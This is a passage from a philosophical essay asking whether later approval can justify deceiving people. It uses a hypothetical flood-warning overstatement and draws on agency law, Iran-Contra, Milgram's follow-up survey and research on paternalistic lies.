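The claim that people *could* rationally assent is also too weak, because the defence from later approval requires that they *would*. One farmer might rationally welcome an exaggerated flood warning because he knows he puts things off, while a neighbour with the same land and information might rationally insist on the true figure. Simmons says that someone who appeals to what fully rational people would agree to is really arguing that the arrangement is a good one, and the same applies to an appeal to what people could rationally accept.

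Lepoutre's argument about autonomy is stronger because it relies less on assent. A deceiver can threaten people's autonomy, he argues, by interfering with how they form their beliefs, by giving them false beliefs to act on, and by using them for purposes that are not their own. He thinks educational falsehoods threaten autonomy less than ordinary deception does in the last two ways. Someone who cares about the environment and someone who cares about industry will both plan better if they know that the climate is changing. If only an inflated impression of scientific agreement will convince them, the deception helps them pursue their own aims. Lepoutre concedes that the experts still bypass people's scrutiny of the evidence, but argues that the benefits can outweigh this.

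The falsehood must also improve understanding more than it harms it, and there must be no honest way to achieve the same gain. Lepoutre thinks the second condition is easiest to meet when the matter is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and influential media spread misinformation. He adds that experts should not judge alone whether these conditions are met.

The flood warning is urgent, but it is hard to see how it could meet the first condition. Someone worried about sunburn has little need to know whether the ozone layer has a hole in it or a very thin patch, but someone deciding whether to close a shop or move an elderly relative needs to know whether the chance of a flood is 30% or 100%. A resident who wrongly treats 30% as no danger is off by 30 percentage points, and believing the announcement would increase his error to 70. The announcement may still lead him to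 the choice he would have made if he had understood the risk, but it won't have improved his understanding.

The second condition is doubtful too. A 30% chance is much easier to explain than atmospheric chemistry. The system could say that three out of ten warnings like this one would be followed by a flood, and show how high the water would reach on each street. If that persuades the people who had misunderstood, the system doesn't need to lie to them. Those who still want to stay probably disagree about what to do, and Lepoutre's argument isn't meant to justify using a falsehood to correct that kind of disagreement.

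### Fauci and masks

Lepoutre does not think every well-meant falsehood qualifies. His main contrast is with Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Lepoutre, Fauci deliberately played down the effectiveness of masks early on, and later explained he had done so partly to prevent a shortage among health workers.

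Lepoutre rejects the view that experts must never deceive the public, but he shares the critics' qualms about the mask case. Suppose a woman mainly wants to avoid catching the virus. If she believes that masks don't work, she will go without one and be more likely to catch it. If officials gave her that belief to save masks for hospitals, they used her for a purpose she may not have shared. Unlike the person who imagines a hole in the ozone layer, she doesn't understand anything else better as a result.

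People disagree about whether Fauci deceived anyone. An honest mistake would not be deception, and Lepoutre mentions the effectiveness of masks as a question on which scientists may disagree. The headline of the *Newsweek* report he cites is about an email in which Fauci called masks "not really effective in keeping out virus". If Fauci said the same thing in emails as in public, he may have believed it. Or he may have thought that masks helped a little and let the shortage influence how he described them, which would be harder to classify.

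If officials deceived the public about how well masks work, people's approval of the aim doesn't show that they would have approved of the deception. Many people would presumably have agreed that nurses needed the masks more than they did, but officials could have asked the public to leave the masks for hospitals without saying anything false. Perhaps too few people would have complied. But those who would have refused are also the least likely to endorse the deception, so a defender cannot use their expected refusal to show that the lie was necessary and then count the same people as approving of it.

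### Trust, and who checks the experts

Even a deception that people could accept in principle may damage their trust when they discover it. Lepoutre admits that this is a particular danger where he thinks educational falsehoods are most useful, because hostile media will look for them and may misrepresent the reasons behind them. He replies that honesty can also damage trust. If people think disagreement is a sign of bad science, they may trust scientists less when a panel publishes its disagreements.

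He acknowledges that existing evidence doesn't show which does more damage, since most studies do not separate educational falsehoods from other kinds. But he takes some comfort in trust in science remaining quite high even though scientists already hide disagreements. This is weak evidence, because people who have never heard of the practice cannot have lost trust over it. It would be more useful to measure how people react when they are told.

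Oversight is difficult for a similar reason. Experts can't explain at the time why they are telling a falsehood without giving it away. Lepoutre suggests that scientific panels should include people with a range of values, and that a committee of policy advisers or randomly chosen citizens could compare a panel's findings with its public statements. The committee would question the panel about any distortions and alert the public to any that served no proper purpose. At least the experts would then not be the only ones deciding whether a falsehood is acceptable. But the committee would still be deciding on behalf of people who don't know about the falsehood.

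### Could the deceiver say it in public?

Would-be deceivers can check their reasoning by asking, as Kant proposed, whether they could announce their policy in advance without defeating its purpose. Korsgaard applies this test to lying to the murderer at the door and finds that the lie passes. You could tell the whole world that you lie to murderers, and the one at your door would still believe you, because he thinks you don't know he is a murderer.

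The flood-warning policy fails Kant's test. If residents knew that the system says "certain" when it estimates a 30% chance of a flood, they would take "certain" to mean 30%. The plan to reveal the overstatement after twelve months does not change this, since the test is whether the policy would still work if it were announced beforehand. The plan also makes the policy unlikely to work for long, because residents will then know that the system exaggerates.

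Passing the test does not show that there is a good reason to lie. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey to find suitable people to give money to. Someone who has found him out could lie to get the money, and her lie would work even if everyone in her position lied, because the philanthropist thinks nobody knows what he is doing. Korsgaard's argument does not show that this lie is impermissible. But none of the reasons for lying to the murderer apply to it, and Korsgaard thinks it would be better to tell the philanthropist that you know what he is doing.

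Sissela Bok proposed a more practical test in her book *Lying* (1978), which Fullinwider paraphrases in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Anyone tempted to lie should first consider whether there is an honest alternative, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect the general practice of telling the truth. They should then ask how their reasons would strike other reasonable people. Since they may get this wrong, they should ask real people, starting with friends and colleagues and going on to "persons of all allegiances". If there is no time for this, they can sometimes justify themselves afterwards. If they can't do that either, they should lie only if they can imagine reasonable people in different positions knowing about the lie and endorsing it.

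Bok wants liars to consult others because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it is for a good cause, but people who have been lied to seldom agree. Fullinwider retells Bok's example of a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of this method and has never imagined someone spreading such rumours about her.

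If the deceiver is the one imagining what people would say, his failure to imagine their approval should be stronger evidence that they would disapprove than his success is that they would approve. Suppose, using invented figures, that a man who wants to go ahead with his deceptions imagines approval in 95 out of 100 cases where people would approve, and in 60 out of 100 where they would not. If both kinds of case are equally common, people would approve in about 61% of the cases where he imagines approval, which is not much better than a coin toss. They would approve in only about 11% of the cases where he cannot imagine it.

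This imbalance depends on his wanting to go ahead. An anxious friend who can never imagine anyone enjoying a surprise would often be wrong about people like Ana, so her failure to imagine approval would be poor evidence. If even she thought Ana would be delighted, that would be useful evidence. But most people planning a deception are not like her, because they usually start with a reason to want it to be acceptable.

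If a deceiver cannot imagine people approving and deceives them anyway, he knowingly overrides what he takes to be their wishes, which is another reason to count the failure against him. He has acted badly towards them even if they later say they are pleased.

If the person imagining their reaction were impartial and almost never wrong, the figures above would give no reason to discount a prediction of approval. For small matters this may be enough, and Ana's friends did not need to do much more than know her well. But accurately predicting what the shopkeeper would choose does not give him the chance to choose it. When the deceived have something important to decide, imagined approval is not enough, even if the deceiver is right that they would approve.

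### Agreeing beforehand to a rule

If the main objection is that people never get to choose, the obvious remedy is advance authorisation, in which they approve a rule allowing deception instead of a particular lie.

Korsgaard doubts that this will work. If she asked her doctor not to tell her if she had a fatal illness, as the philosopher in Lipkin's story did, and later asked directly whether she had one, she could not be certain the answer was true. She also wonders whether anyone who had agreed to be lied to, without specifying what about, would still trust the person they had made the agreement with.

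The more often the deceiver acts on the agreement, the more the agreement weakens the deception. Suppose that 100 announcements are made across many towns that a flood is certain, and that everyone knows five of them deliberately overstate a 30% risk, but not which five. If floods follow all 95 sincere announcements and, on average, 1.5 of the others, a resident who hears an announcement should put the chance of a flood at 96.5%. If 50 of the 100 are overstatements, the chance falls to 65%. If all of them are, it falls to 30%, and the false announcement gives residents the same information as an honest one would have.

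If residents reason this way, a town could authorise an occasional overstatement and lose little of its effect, though some residents might use the rule as an excuse to ignore inconvenient warnings. But the town could not authorise the policy of overstating every 30% risk and expect it to keep working. A company whose staff agree to receive fake phishing emails is in a better position, because it wants them to become more suspicious of emails, whereas a flood-warning system works only if people believe its warnings.

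Bok's advice to consult people of all allegiances suggests how a town might adopt such a rule. It could hold an open debate before the flood season that includes livestock farmers and people caring for relatives, as well as those who expect to leave quickly. They would need to discuss how likely a flood must be before the system may exaggerate, and when it must tell them that it has done so. Fullinwider acknowledges that people usually cannot consult the public before telling a lie, but flood warnings are predictable enough for a town to discuss a rule ahead of time. The debate would take time, and the publicity would make later warnings less convincing. The debate might also identify residents who would leave after an honest warning if someone sent a bus for their parents, so the system would have reason to deceive fewer people.

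Lepoutre cites Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson among the democratic theorists who argue that debating a policy in secret can be useful, partly because people in politics can then change their minds without being punished politically. He says these theorists widely agree that such secrecy can be made compatible with democratic accountability, and he hopes similar safeguards could work for educational falsehoods. A public can openly approve secrecy, since it can decide who may meet in private, about what and for how long, without hearing what they say.

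Lying is different from holding a closed meeting, though. People who know that a meeting is closed know that they are missing something, so they can demand the minutes or treat the outcome with suspicion. Someone who believes a false flood warning does not know that she is missing anything. An argument for publicly approved secrecy therefore does not automatically extend to deception.

But the town could use approved secrecy instead of lying. Residents could agree in advance that the system will tell everyone to leave whenever the chance of a severe flood reaches 30%, without giving the exact figure until later. An instruction to leave would not deceive anyone, because residents would know what could have triggered it. They would lose the chance to weigh the exact risk on the day, but they would have accepted this when they adopted the rule. The instruction might also be less effective than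 the lie. The case includes no figure for how many people would obey it, and the number could be much closer to 50,000 than to 90,000.

### Consent through someone else

Another proposal comes from social research, where psychologists often need to mislead the people they study. In one notorious example, Stanley Milgram told participants that they were giving another person electric shocks as part of a learning test, but he was studying whether they would obey him. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* cites a survey of over 1,000 articles published in four social psychology journals between 1959 and 1979, which found that 58% of the studies involved some deception.

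Clarke rejects consent sought afterwards because, as in the emergency trials, it comes too late for participants to decide whether to take part. He also rejects a proposal to ask similar people whether they would mind and treat their answers as the participants' consent. Some participants will be unlike their peers, and in any case people are autonomous only if they make their own decisions. Both criticisms apply equally to a government that polls people to find out what a deceived public would say.

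Clarke instead proposes *indirect consent*, which he compares to buying an unfamiliar food. Most shoppers don't understand the list of ingredients, but they can rationally decide to eat the product because they trust the agency that regulates it. Similarly, suppose a potential volunteer for an experiment has a trusted relative, whom Clarke calls Aunt Mabel. The researchers tell Aunt Mabel about the deception, and she considers whether the experiment would be good for the volunteer and gives advice without revealing the secret. The volunteer still doesn't know what the deception is, but can make an informed decision about whether to trust Aunt Mabel.

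Few people have an aunt who could advise them in this way, so Clarke suggests that an independent institution could do something similar. It would examine an experiment and announce, for example, that most people would benefit from taking part but people with certain personalities should stay away. This is less reliable than advice from someone who knows you, and it assumes that people can recognise their own personality type. But it comes closer to meeting Korsgaard's conditions than imagined approval does, because the participants know that an adviser they trust has seen the plan, and they are free to refuse.

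Indirect consent would be very hard to get for the flood warning. Each household would need to choose an adviser, and the system would have to tell thousands of advisers the true figure without any of them repeating it. An adviser who knew that a resident could not climb stairs would also have no need to recommend deceiving him, since she could tell him to leave. Clarke himself sees no realistic prospect of getting indirect consent from the public outside the laboratory. He concludes that researchers who want to respect people's autonomy should reproduce such studies in a laboratory or not conduct them.

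It is also hard to let people refuse outside the laboratory. A system that sends warnings by phone could let residents choose. Those who know they hesitate too long could sign up for exaggerated warnings, as some people set their clocks fast, and everyone else would receive the honest figure. The residents who signed up would really have authorised the deception. But neighbours would compare their phones within minutes, and many of the 40,000 people whom the lie would have moved would probably never sign up. A town that relies on a siren or a radio broadcast could not offer this choice, so it would have to adopt the same rule for everyone, including the people who voted against it.

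## Who can approve a deception on behalf of a whole population?

Suppose the town never adopts a rule. After the twelve months, the flood-warning system's owners reveal the overstatement, the residents vote on it, and a majority approves. It is unclear what the vote settles for the residents who lost. The law has detailed rules for a simpler case, in which one person approves what someone else did in her name.

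### Ratification in the law of agency

An agent acts for another person, the principal. Suppose a gallery owner tells her buyer to spend no more than $10,000, and he pays $15,000 for a painting in her name. She can usually refuse the purchase, unless the seller had good reason to think she had authorised it. She can also ratify it, and the law then treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. American lawyers usually take these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars.

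The law recognises a kind of approval that works backwards in time, which Van De Veer found mysterious when philosophers claimed it for consent, but the conditions are strict. The law professor Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and approve of something specific. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from an American federal appeals court, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

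DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court would not accept that argument without looking further into the facts, because nothing in the client's paperwork indicated that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

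Under the Restatement, an agent can't rely on his principal's approval if he obtained it by misrepresentation or if she gave it only to avoid a loss. In one illustration, an agent lends out his principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy, which means treating the loan as hers, but the agent is still liable to her for making it.

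Both exceptions matter in the town. If the owners tell residents that the system's estimate was 60%, or keep quiet about people who got hurt on the roads, a favourable vote is worth very little. And if they offer to pay the shopkeeper's motel bill, he may accept only to cut his losses and, like the client in Colorado, can do so without approving of what they did.

Silence does not easily count as approval either. In South African law, a principal who did nothing has ratified only if her conduct has no other reasonable interpretation. In German law, the other party to a contract can demand an answer from the principal, and if none comes within two weeks, the law treats this as a refusal. If the town followed the German rule, residents who ignored the ballot would count as voting no.

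The law is more tolerant of approval given in hindsight. DeMott compares the right to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well. Some legal systems limit this by setting deadlines or by letting the other party withdraw before ratification. A gallery owner who ratifies the purchase because the painting has doubled in value hasn't shown that her buyer was right to overspend, and a population that votes to approve a deception after a flood hasn't shown that the deception was right either.

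### Who is the principal?

Applying these rules to a deceived public raises a more basic difficulty. Agency involves a principal, an agent and an outsider the agent deals with. If the agent lies to the outsider, the principal's approval does not excuse the lie. DeMott points out that a principal who ratifies a contract also becomes responsible for any misrepresentations the agent used to get it. In the United States, the people who argue that someone ratified an act are nearly always outsiders, because ratification gives them another party to hold liable.

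If the town council is the principal and the system is its agent, the residents are the outsiders. If the council ratified the announcement, it would share the blame for deceiving them, and the system would still be at fault. The council also could not easily accept the successful evacuation and disown the lie that produced it, because most legal systems do not let a principal ratify only the attractive parts of a deal at an outsider's expense. It could still discipline the people who ran the system, since some legal systems, such as the French and Belgian, let a principal ratify a deal and keep her claims against the agent.

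We could instead treat the residents as principals whom their agent misled. The closest rule then covers disloyal agents, such as one who sells his own house to the person he is buying for. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal's consent can keep such conduct from breaching the agent's duty if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses all the material facts. He may leave out only facts that the principal already knows or has indicated she doesn't want to know, just as Lipkin's philosopher indicated that he didn't want to know about his cancer.

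A single person can give up a claim to damages by ratifying a deception. In a case involving forgeries connected with a loan, a jury awarded a woman named Joyce $30,000 in damages against a man named Rodrigues. The California Supreme Court held that he owed her no damages because she had ratified the forgeries.

Company law applies a similar idea to groups. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, if shareholders knowingly and freely assent to an agent's disloyal act after full disclosure, their assent can in effect cleanse it. This is probably the closest legal model for a population's approval. But these shareholders are voting on the affairs of a company they have agreed to run by voting. Their vote might excuse a director for secretly profiting from a company contract, but not for injuring a shareholder in a car accident.

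### Consent between states

In international law, a government can consent for its whole population. If it allows a neighbour's troops to cross its territory, the crossing does not wrong the state, even if many citizens object. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the principle in Article 20 of its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*. A state's valid consent prevents an act from being wrongful "in relation to" that state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If the troops cross two countries and only one has agreed, the other can still complain.

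The International Law Commission did not extend this principle to consent given afterwards. In a 1979 debate, one member said such consent was in effect waiver, which would be only a mitigating circumstance. The final articles, from 2001, give waiver more effect. Under Article 45, an injured state that validly waives its claim can no longer invoke the other state's responsibility. In its commentary, the Commission adds that a waiver may be invalid if the wrongdoer obtained it by coercion or by misrepresenting the facts.

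Suppose the troops cross without permission, and the government later says it does not mind. The government can then decide only whether to pursue the matter, like the woman whose neighbour took her car without asking.

This is consistent with the law of agency. The gallery owner can make a purchase valid from the start because she is deciding whether to take on a deal that someone made for her. A deceived population is much more like the government, which is deciding whether to complain about something that someone did to it.

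### Breaking the law in the open

Politicians have also asked for approval after the fact, usually for breaking the law in an emergency. John Locke gave the best-known defence of this in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that rulers need some power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against it. One of his examples is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. Locke thought that people generally accept such acts when they are plainly for the public good, and that this acceptance makes prerogative legitimate. He also held that no judge on earth can settle a dispute between the people and their ruler over whether he has abused it.

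Abraham Lincoln relied on later approval at the start of the American Civil War. Congress was not sitting when the fighting began in April 1861. Lincoln enlarged the army and navy, blockaded southern ports and allowed his commanders to suspend habeas corpus, which entitles prisoners to have a court examine their detention. In July he told Congress that he had enlarged the forces, "whether strictly legal or not", because he trusted that it would ratify this. In August Congress passed an act approving his military orders as if it had authorised them beforehand. The act did not mention habeas corpus, and Congress did not authorise its suspension until 1863.

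In the same year, the Supreme Court ruled on the capture of ships by the navy while it enforced the blockade. It held, by five votes to four, that Lincoln had the power to impose the blockade. The majority added that if he had needed approval, the act of Congress would have supplied it. The dissenters thought that captures made before Congress acted were void and that later ratification could not make them valid. Congress could forgive the president for bypassing it, but the captures also affected the ships' owners.

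The legal scholar Oren Gross developed this tradition into a proposal in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argues that officials may break the law in a grave emergency if they openly admit it and submit to the public's judgement. The public may then ratify what they did, for example by re-electing or pardoning them, or punish them. Gross thinks officials will hesitate because they can't know in advance which it will do. Critics such as the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus object that Gross gives up on governing emergencies by law. A frightened majority may also approve too easily when the harm falls on an unpopular minority.

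Even if Gross can answer his critics, the defence of an open act does not apply to a deception. The man in Locke's example can see people pulling down his house. The owners of the captured ships knew they had lost them and went to court. Within weeks of Lincoln's first order on habeas corpus, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the president had no power to suspend it. Lincoln did not comply, but people were arguing about his powers long before Congress had to decide whether to approve. In the flood case, the residents can't start arguing until the owners tell them about the deception.

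The owners might promise to meet Gross's condition after twelve months, but until then nobody can challenge the practice, claim compensation for it or vote against the officials who allowed it. Bailey's defence of Roosevelt has the same problem. On Bailey's account, Roosevelt misled the public because he expected it to refuse. Lincoln, by contrast, told Congress what he had done and asked it to ratify his orders.

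### The finding of December 1985

In the Iran-Contra affair, officials got their approval late and in secret. Since 1974, American law had required the president to approve each CIA covert action by finding that it was important to national security. In November 1985, American-made HAWK missiles were shipped to Iran from Israeli stocks, although the administration's public policy was not to sell arms to countries that supported terrorism. A company that the CIA secretly owned helped transport the missiles, but no presidential finding covered its part. According to a document in the Reagan Library, the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, had a finding drafted to "cover retroactively" the use of the company.

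President Reagan signed the finding on 5 December. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of the congressional investigation, describes how little scrutiny it received. John Poindexter, who had just become national security adviser, gave it to Reagan at a daily briefing without the usual staff review. Poindexter testified that the finding mattered to him mainly because it was retroactive. Nobody made copies, and the original went into a safe. Poindexter briefed Secretary of State George Shultz on the dealings with Iran that day but did not mention the finding. Two days later Reagan met his senior advisers to discuss whether to continue the sales, and according to two of those present, neither the November shipment nor the finding came up.

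At that meeting the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected that the sales were illegal. Shultz recalled Reagan replying that the American people would never forgive him if he failed to free the hostages in Lebanon "over this legal question". Shultz took this as frustrated banter, not a proposal to break the law. Reagan was still predicting how the public would judge him, perhaps correctly, since most Americans presumably wanted the hostages home. But they could want that and still object to a government that condemned such sales in public while making them in secret.

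The finding was the only approval for the CIA's part in the shipment. It made the whole project look like a trade of arms for hostages, and Poindexter, Reagan's adviser, tore it up soon after the sales became public in November 1986. In testimony reproduced by Brown University, he said he did so because it would have been a "significant political embarrassment" to the president, who had not authorised him to destroy it. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan did not recall signing it.

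Poindexter also relied on approval that he never asked for. Officials used some of the proceeds of the arms sales to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had banned such aid. The Independent Counsel's *President Reagan*, part of the prosecutor's report on the affair, records Poindexter's testimony that he did not tell Reagan about this but believed that Reagan would have approved. Two of Reagan's colleagues testified that he was "shocked" when he found out. Poindexter may still have been right, since Reagan might have reacted differently if asked at the time. But Poindexter could have checked, because he had only one person to ask and briefed him every day.

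Congress rewrote the law in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a finding may not "authorize or sanction" a covert action that has already occurred. If there is no time to write a finding before the president decides, only the writing can be delayed, by up to 48 hours, and someone must record the decision when he makes it.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) describes the ban as a restatement of existing law, which suggests the committee believed a president had no power to approve a covert action retroactively in 1985 either. The committee wanted presidents to think through the foreign policy interests an operation would serve before approving it, so that nobody could invent them afterwards. It also wanted approvals in writing, so that officials could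 not later claim without proof that the president had agreed orally.

The statute covers operations meant to influence conditions abroad, so it would not apply to a flood warning. It also prohibits any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media", even if the president approves it in writing beforehand and informs the intelligence committees. An elected president can therefore approve secret operations on the public's behalf, but not covert actions meant to influence that public. Most official lies are not covert actions, so the statute does not prohibit them.

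### Eighty thousand to twenty thousand

The vote in the town can avoid many of these problems. Suppose all 100,000 residents learn the full facts and answer freely, and 80,000 approve of the overstatement while 20,000 do not. Suppose 500 people were injured while leaving.

The town's 80% approval rate does not show who the objectors are. If all 20,000 objectors are among the 40,000 people who left only because of the lie, just half of that group approves of it. If none of them are, all 40,000 approve.

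It is also unclear how many injuries the lie caused. If everyone who left ran the same risk, about 220 of the 500 injured people left only because of the overstatement, and about 280 would have left after an honest warning. Some of the 280 may have a complaint too, since they might have avoided a crash without the extra 40,000 people the lie put on the roads. If the injured voted like everyone else, 400 of them approve and 100 do not.

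The majority can still decide whether to keep the system and whether to dismiss the people who ran it. If it has the legal power, it can spare them from punishment. It can also adopt a rule for the next flood season, which would authorise in advance any overstatement the rule allowed. The 20,000 would have to live with that rule as they live with other laws they voted against. Somebody has to make these decisions for the whole town, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to do it.

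The majority can't give up the claims of the 100 injured people who object. Joyce lost her $30,000 by ratifying the forgeries because the claim was hers to give up, and a vote by her neighbours would not have had the same effect. Each of the 400 injured people who approve can likewise give up the claim for their own injury, but neither they nor the tens of thousands of unhurt residents who approve can give up anyone else's.

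Someone might object that democracies impose burdens on minorities all the time. A town can vote to build a flood barrier across a farmer's field, and if the vote is lawful, the farmer has to put up with it. But he can argue against the barrier before the vote, and he can demand compensation. If he is outvoted, it would be odd for his neighbours to say that he consented.

A legislature can also pass a law that stops injured people from suing. The 1863 statute on habeas corpus did something like this by giving officials a legal defence if they had made arrests on Lincoln's orders. Such a law may sometimes be wise, but it takes away people's claims, which is different from people choosing to give them up.

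The objectors who were not hurt have a smaller complaint, but the majority can't withdraw it for them. Even if a deception does not wrong people who would endorse it, the vote supports that defence for the 80,000 residents who approved and undermines it for the 20,000 who objected. Anyone who says the majority's approval justified deceiving everyone must also explain why that approval should count for the people who disagree.

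This does not give every objector a veto. If the overstatement saved enough lives, it might have been right even though it wronged some people. Locke's homeowner seems to be in this position. His neighbours may have been right to pull down his house, but they still owe him a new one, however grateful they are. But this defence of the overstatement relies on the lives it saved rather than on the vote.

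The vote also cannot include people who have died. Suppose a woman is fatally injured during the evacuation. She loses more than any survivor, but she never learns that the chance of a flood was 30%, so she never judges the deception. Her children may be able to settle a legal claim for her death, and they can forgive the owners for their own loss, but neither would be her approval. Under the American Law Institute's rules, even an agent she had chosen would lose his authority once he knew that she was dead.

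Later generations can't approve in her place. In American law, someone who was a child when an agent acted can ratify the act after growing up, though English law also requires her to have had legal capacity when the agent acted. But even American law requires the principal to have existed at that time, which rules out most of Bailey's grateful posterity. The United States did exist in 1940, so perhaps its government could ratify what Roosevelt did in the country's name, though the approval would then come from the government he headed rather than the voters he deceived.

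## What happens when deceived people learn the truth?

The 80% approval rate in the town's vote was invented. A deceiver who relies on later approval has to predict the real rate, and some evidence can help. Psychologists often mislead people, tell them the truth and then ask them questions. In a few other cases, large numbers of people found out about a deception that nobody had meant them to judge.

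When people learn they were deceived, their approval is only part of what matters. Someone can be glad she took part in an experiment and still hold a false belief she picked up there, or forgive a deceiver without ever trusting him again. The owners of the flood-warning system would want residents to approve of the deception, but they would also need them to understand the real risk and leave when the next alarm sounds.

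### Milgram's volunteers

The best-known figures on later approval come from Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks were fake and an accomplice acted out the pain. Two-thirds of the volunteers went on to the highest level, 450 volts, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. Milgram later mailed 800 participants a questionnaire and a report explaining how he had deceived them and why he thought it necessary.

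Most people deceived in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment were later glad they had taken part. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43% were very glad, 40% were glad, and only 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. The American Scholar adds that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over, though it gave some people nightmares.

These figures do not depend much on who replied. The Independent reports 659 replies, so about 550 people were glad. Even if everyone who did not reply regretted taking part, more than two-thirds of the 800 would have been glad.

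But Milgram asked whether people were glad to have been in the experiment, and a volunteer could be glad and still think Milgram should not have lied to him. The man whom the hoodlums kept off the doomed plane was glad too. In *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, Wilson (2014) describes a stricter test, which he calls counterfactual consent: a person agrees to something, and no fact she is unaware of would have made her refuse. He imagines agreeing to let a colleague put his photograph "on the website", thinking of the department's site when the colleague means a different one. The colleague has Wilson's counterfactual consent only if Wilson would still have agreed had he known which site it was. Milgram's volunteers agreed to a study of memory. Some of those who were glad afterwards might well have refused a study of whether they would hurt a stranger on command.

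The report that came with the questionnaire makes the answers harder to interpret. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher examined the replies in Yale's archive with two colleagues. In *Happy to have been of service* (2015), they argue that the participants' happiness needs more explaining than their lack of distress, and that they were happy because Milgram had convinced them that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. He had told them that the experiments were among the first attempts to study obedience scientifically. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were confused or even troubled until they saw the scientific benefit, and content once Milgram persuaded them that the cause was noble.

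Some participants may have first learned the truth from the report. According to Discover, Milgram told people what had really happened as soon as the experiment ended. The writer Gina Perry, who also worked in the Yale archive, disputes this. Pacific Standard's *Electric Schlock* reports that she found about three-quarters of the participants left the laboratory without a proper debriefing. If she is right, many of them learned that the shocks were fake from the same report in which they read why the deception had been worthwhile.

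The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied what participants had said earlier, in interviews that Milgram's staff recorded just after the sessions. The Psychologist, reporting on this work, describes the later survey answers as justifications "coloured by the debrief". In the interviews, relatively few people said that they had continued out of commitment to the experimenter, and others said they had trusted him not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher reply in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that these findings confirm and extend their own account. The two sides mainly disagree about why people obeyed, so we cannot tell from the interviews how many would have said that evening that they were glad. The interviews suggest that pride in the research was less prominent before Milgram wrote to the participants.

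Milgram sent the report to everyone he surveyed, so nobody can say what the approval rate would have been without it. A defender of the experiments could reply that people needed the report to judge them properly, and that an informed verdict is the one that counts. That reply is fair if the report was accurate and gave the case against the deception as well as the case for it. But Milgram wrote the report himself, and he was not neutral about his own experiments.

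### Lies told for the other person's benefit

Milgram deceived people for science, but the owners of the flood-warning system would say they deceived the residents for the residents' own good. People seem to react differently to that kind of deception.

Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* describes experiments by Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Eric Greenberg, published in 2018 as *Paternalistic Lies*. In one game, a sender reported something like the result of a coin toss to a receiver. The receiver got a ticket for a $10 lottery that day if the sender told the truth, or a ticket for a $30 lottery in three months if the sender lied. Not everyone would rather wait for the larger prize, so a sender who lied to help was guessing what the receiver wanted. The researchers call such a lie paternalistic. In other versions, the lie earned the receiver two $10 tickets instead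 of one, so the sender didn't have to guess.

Receivers of paternalistic lies punished the liars, judged them less moral than people who had told the truth, and were less satisfied with what they got. They also tended to suspect bad intentions and to feel that the liar had reduced their autonomy and misread their preferences. People who got the second ticket did not react this way.

The researchers also asked people to judge imaginary cases, such as falsely praising a colleague's presentation. Participants thought this was less moral when the colleague had never said that she preferred comfort to candour. Saying "I only meant to help" afterwards did not improve the liar's standing. This suggests that an announcement after twelve months would do little for the owners' standing, since they would mostly be saying that they had meant to help.

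A lottery ticket matters much less than a flood, and people may forgive a stranger less readily than a friend or a public service with a good record. But these experiments are more informative than Milgram's survey in one respect, because they compare lies that were all supposed to help and show that people care whether the liar knew what they wanted or only assumed it. Ana's friends knew that she liked surprises, while the flood-warning system has almost no information about the people it deceives except that half the town would stay after an honest warning. For a resident who misunderstood the 30% figure, the overstatement may be like the extra ticket. For a farmer who understood it and wanted to stay with his animals, it is more like having to wait three months for a prize he did not choose.

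### Patients held against their will

Psychiatrists have tested a prediction of later approval more directly than anyone else, though they studied coercion, not deception. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975), the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what became known as the "thank you" theory of committing people to hospital. Under this theory, a hospital should hold and treat someone against her will only if she could be expected to be grateful once she recovered. This is close to Dworkin's wager about children, applied to adults whose illness impairs their judgement.

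In *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), Stefan Priebe and colleagues examined whether patients in England later approved of having been hospitalised involuntarily. They collected records on 1,570 such patients, interviewed half of them within a week of admission, and interviewed about half of that group again a year later. Of the patients interviewed after a year, 40% thought their admission had been justified.

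Of the roughly 400 people who gave a verdict after a year, about 160 approved. Those 160 were only a tenth of everyone the hospitals had admitted, because most patients gave no verdict. The approval rate among all patients would be about 85% if all the missing patients approved and about 10% if none did, so the missing answers matter far more here than in Milgram's survey. The missing patients may include both the angriest, who refused to talk to researchers, and some who had recovered well and wanted to put the experience behind them.

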